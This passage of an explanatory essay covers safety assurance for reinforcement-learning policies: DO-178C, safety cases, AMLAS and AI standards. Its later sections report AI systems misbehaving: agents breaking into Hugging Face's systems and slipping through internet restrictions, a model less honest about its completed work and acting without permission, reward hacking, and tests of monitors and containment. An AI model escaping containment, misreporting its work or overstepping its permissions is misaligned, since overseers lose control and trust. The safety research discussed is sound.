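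When an engineer changes the program, the team works out which requirements, lines of code and tests the change affects, and reviews and tests those again. The team also keeps every version, along with a record of the tools that built it.

RTCA points out in the standard that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. The authorities instead accept a judgement that the care taken in development is enough for the danger involved.

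### What a trained policy can satisfy

A developer who applied the same steps to the walker would get through some of them easily.

| Step | Lift interlock | Walker's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements before development | The motor never runs with a door open | The walker falls in at most 1 episode in 1,000 |
| Tracing | Each line belongs to a requirement | No parameter belongs to a requirement |
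| Review | A colleague reads the program | A colleague reads the training code, the simulator and the reward, but learns little from the parameters |
| Structural coverage | Uncovered code reveals untested behaviour | One or two observations can execute all the code |
| Version records | Source code and tools | Parameters, training code, settings, seed and hardware |
| Controlled changes | Engineers retest what the change affects | Retraining can affect everything |

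A developer can meet the coverage requirement without learning anything from it. The program that runs the network multiplies and adds in a fixed sequence, so the tests would reach full coverage within a fraction of a second of walking, even if the walker fell on the next stride. Coverage tests exercise the interlock's decisions because those are in its branches, but the walker's decisions depend on about 5,700 parameters that the program reads as data. DO-178C also has rules for data files, but they suit values that an engineer can check against a document, such as an aircraft's maximum weight. They don't suit the walker's parameters, because nobody can say what any one of them should be.

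The developer can trace the requirement about falls only as far as the reward and the rule for ending an episode. Even that link is weak, because a policy can earn a high return and still fall.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give a broader list of the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering: a responsible human can take over, the system behaves deterministically enough to test, its operating conditions are well defined, and its specification is correct and complete before use. They argue that these assumptions fail for AI systems, such as an emergency brake that has to act faster than any driver could. But they also distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by a particular learning technique. A hand-written emergency brake would face the same unpredictable traffic, and nobody could write a complete specification for it either. A frozen walker on a simulated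 flat floor, with its random torques switched off, meets most of the assumptions. Instability comes from the technique, and it affects the development process most when the developer retrains.

### One process, many products

Evidence about a process helps if following the process makes a good product more likely. For the ten training runs, three of which produced walkers that cannot stand, the developer's records would list the same reviewed code, settings and approvals. Only the seed would differ, so an inspector who read all ten records could not pick out the three failures.

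Amir and colleagues trained 260 PPO policies for the Turtlebot with one method, and two passed every check. The development records for those two would look the same as the records for the other 258, apart from the seed and the length of training, so the two could be identified only by examining the finished policies.

Fixing the seed and hardware lets the developer rebuild the approved policy from archived materials, which satisfies one part of DO-178C. But the certification file still contains no evidence about what training will produce if the setup changes.

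A more consistent training method would make the development process stronger evidence of safety. If 59 out of 59 runs were good, the inspector would have a reason to trust the sixtieth. But developers would have to show this again for each new configuration, and for a large language model even five runs may be too expensive.

### Programmers vary too

One objection is that human programmers are also inconsistent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification, and the versions had different faults. If authorities can accept software written by people, it seems unfair to reject a training algorithm for the same inconsistency.

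DO-178C does not depend on consistent programmers. Even a careless programmer's work goes through many checks while it is still in readable pieces, including reviews of the design and code and tests traced to the requirements. An inspector of a training run can read the code and reward, but these are the same in every run, and the result is a block of numbers. The stronger argument against the policy is therefore that nobody can read it, which is why instability matters so much. If engineers could read a network the way they read the interlock, they could discard the bad seeds after a review.

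The other half of the objection is that conventional software causes deaths too. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Tracing cannot catch that kind of mistake, which is similar to choosing a bad reward in reinforcement learning.

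Boeing's repair does show a difference between fixing conventional software and fixing a learned policy, though. Engineers could state the fault in a sentence, make the function compare two sensors, limit how often it acts, and check those changes against the rest of the program. A developer who found a comparable fault in a policy would add the situation to the training and retrain the policy, which might then lose something else it had learned, as the parking agent did.

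Conventional guarantees do not fully prove that software is safe. Confidence in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rests partly on engineers' judgement and on the record of aircraft already in service. Deep reinforcement learning has no comparable record.

### What "acceptably safe" could mean

When a fixed list of steps does not fit, engineers can write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer chooses the argument and has to defend it.

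Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched one for a system that goes on learning in use. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and it means nothing until the developer says what the system is, where it operates, who is affected and what those people would accept. Beneath it, Bragg and Habli put four claims:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
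- When it learns from a reward or a penalty, it can change its behaviour without introducing a new hazard.
- If it cannot do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Instability weakens the second claim most, because a single update can undo good behaviour. Even a small risk per update adds up. If each update had an independent 1% chance of introducing a hazard, a system that updated itself 100 times would have about a 63% chance of acquiring at least one.

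A developer who freezes the policy can drop the claim about learning and concentrate on the first claim. Bragg and Habli's case for a new approach starts from the idea that a program may decide differently tomorrow because of what it has learned since today. Some of that case is less pressing for a frozen policy, which changes only when the developer chooses to update it.

They also see a drawback in restricting what a system may learn. A system that never does anything wrong may never find out what is safest, just as a child learns from touching something hot, and tight limits may lock in the designers' overcautious idea of safety. They suggest letting the system make its mistakes in simulation, although they accept that the simulator will differ from the real world. They add that humans are also poor at safety decisions, so a learning system might still reduce risk overall. That argument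 is about average risk, and it would need evidence that the policy does better than people at the task in question.

The last two claims depend on detecting problems in time. Bragg and Habli want "leading indicators", warning signs that appear before an accident. Experience with training collapse is discouraging, because the usual warning sign can miss its early stages. Stopping also needs care. In their example, a car that can no longer drive itself safely may have to keep control until it has slowed enough to hand over to the driver.

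Their paper treats the evidence for these claims as out of scope and ends with open questions. One is whether a system should be allowed to update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. The idea looks worse when the learner is unstable, because the same update could change both the system's behaviour and the argument for trusting it.

### AMLAS and its extension

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a more detailed method. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It takes a developer through six stages:

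1. Define the component's role and the system hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn these into safety requirements for the model.
3. Specify and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the decisions made along the way.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Integrate it into the larger system and test it there.

Each stage has a template for part of the safety case, so a reader can follow the argument from a hazard on the road, such as hitting a pedestrian, to the images in a data set. The York team designed the process for supervised learning, in which the developer can examine the data before training.

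The third stage is hard to apply here because the walker generates its own training data. The developer can instead check the simulator, the range of starting positions and the reward in advance. In 2025, Imrie and colleagues, also at York, proposed an adaptation called AMLAS-RL, which builds the argument by going through the stages repeatedly. They demonstrated it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything.

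A single worked example shows how to lay out such an argument, but not how often the argument would still hold after retraining. The fourth stage of AMLAS already requires a log of development decisions. A developer could also use that log to record facts that an average return leaves out, including how many runs they trained, how many failed and how they chose the final policy.

### Where the standards stop

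The standards bodies have mostly started with supervised learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and models built by supervised learning or by unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without being given correct answers. The concept paper requires the model to stay frozen in operation. EASA left reinforcement learning for later work. In November 2025 it opened formal proposals on trustworthy AI to public comment, and these were also limited to supervised and unsupervised learning.

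SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard for AI in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and the two bodies had limited the first edition to supervised learning, with training completed before use.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles as a publicly available specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full standard. The document supplements existing standards on faulty electronics and on hazards that arise without a fault. It covers AI in vehicles generally, so it does not exclude policies trained by reinforcement learning, but none of its main chapters is about that method. Its detailed guidance on data assumes a data set that engineers can specify and inspect. Another chapter covers monitoring a system after release.

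The exclusion in aviation is less arbitrary than it may look. A frozen policy and a frozen image classifier are both networks with fixed parameters, but they differ in where they came from, and much of the evidence these documents call for concerns that origin. For an aircraft maker who wants to use a trained policy now, a more practical option is to build a runtime guard and its fallback to DO-178C, so that the authority does not have to trust the policy.

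### Safety cases for training language models

Companies that build the largest language models do not have to meet any of these standards, but some now write their own safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about developing a system, including training it, as well as deploying it. That matters once a model can do damage during training, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

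In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases a goal to work towards, and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

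According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover three technical matters: what the training rewards, how developers contain the model, and how they monitor it. Developers should review training tasks so that the model earns nothing for reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. They should track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should use versions of the model saved during the run to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. They should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

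Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

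These controls are more like a runtime guard than like DO-178C. Most of them limit the harm a run can do whatever the model learns, which is sensible when the result of training is hard to predict. But they are only as effective as the containment. A few days earlier, an OpenAI agent had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, so it had a way to act that the guard did not cover.

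Instability affects the checks on the model itself more directly. Feng and colleagues' experiment with copies of one half-trained model showed that a good result on a version saved halfway through a run may be weak evidence about the finished model, and that resuming training from that version may not reproduce its good behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines cover the reinforcement learning stage but not the model's later use, so the finished model would need its own safety case.

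The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted a misaligned attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would especially help developers measure rare behaviour, because attempts are more common than successes.

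### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a flagship model less than a month old. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the model had improved in other ways, including being less likely to avoid tasks.

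Feng and colleagues' experiments would lead one to expect a newer version that is better at some things and less candid, but this case is weak evidence that instability was responsible. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the reward or the length of training between the two models, and any of these could have had a systematic effect. To distinguish a systematic effect from bad luck, the company would have to repeat the same training several times and see whether the dishonesty came back. It told the Journal that it hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs, which would be informative if it published the results of each.

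OpenAI had trained the model under its own controls, but it found the problem only by testing the finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to discard it as part of the normal course of business. Factories also routinely discard products that fail inspection, but inspection works only if it measures the right things. OpenAI tested for honesty about completed work. A habit that nobody had thought to test for would have remained in the released model.

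### Since October 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

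The question about incentives is the closest to process assurance, while the other three concern the models themselves. A favourable answer to it would be useful but not conclusive, because the reward in Feng and colleagues' experiment gave the model no reason to hide its failures, and in some runs the model stopped admitting them anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent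 harm during training, so it relied on sandboxes and monitoring. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, which tests the containment against the kind of system it has to contain.

At the end of the month OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt something similar. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common rules would also keep a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety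 incident.

OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers teach models to reason like that. A laboratory could therefore put one pretrained model through several reinforcement learning runs and get models that behave differently with little change in perplexity, so it would have to rely on the other evaluations to detect the differences.
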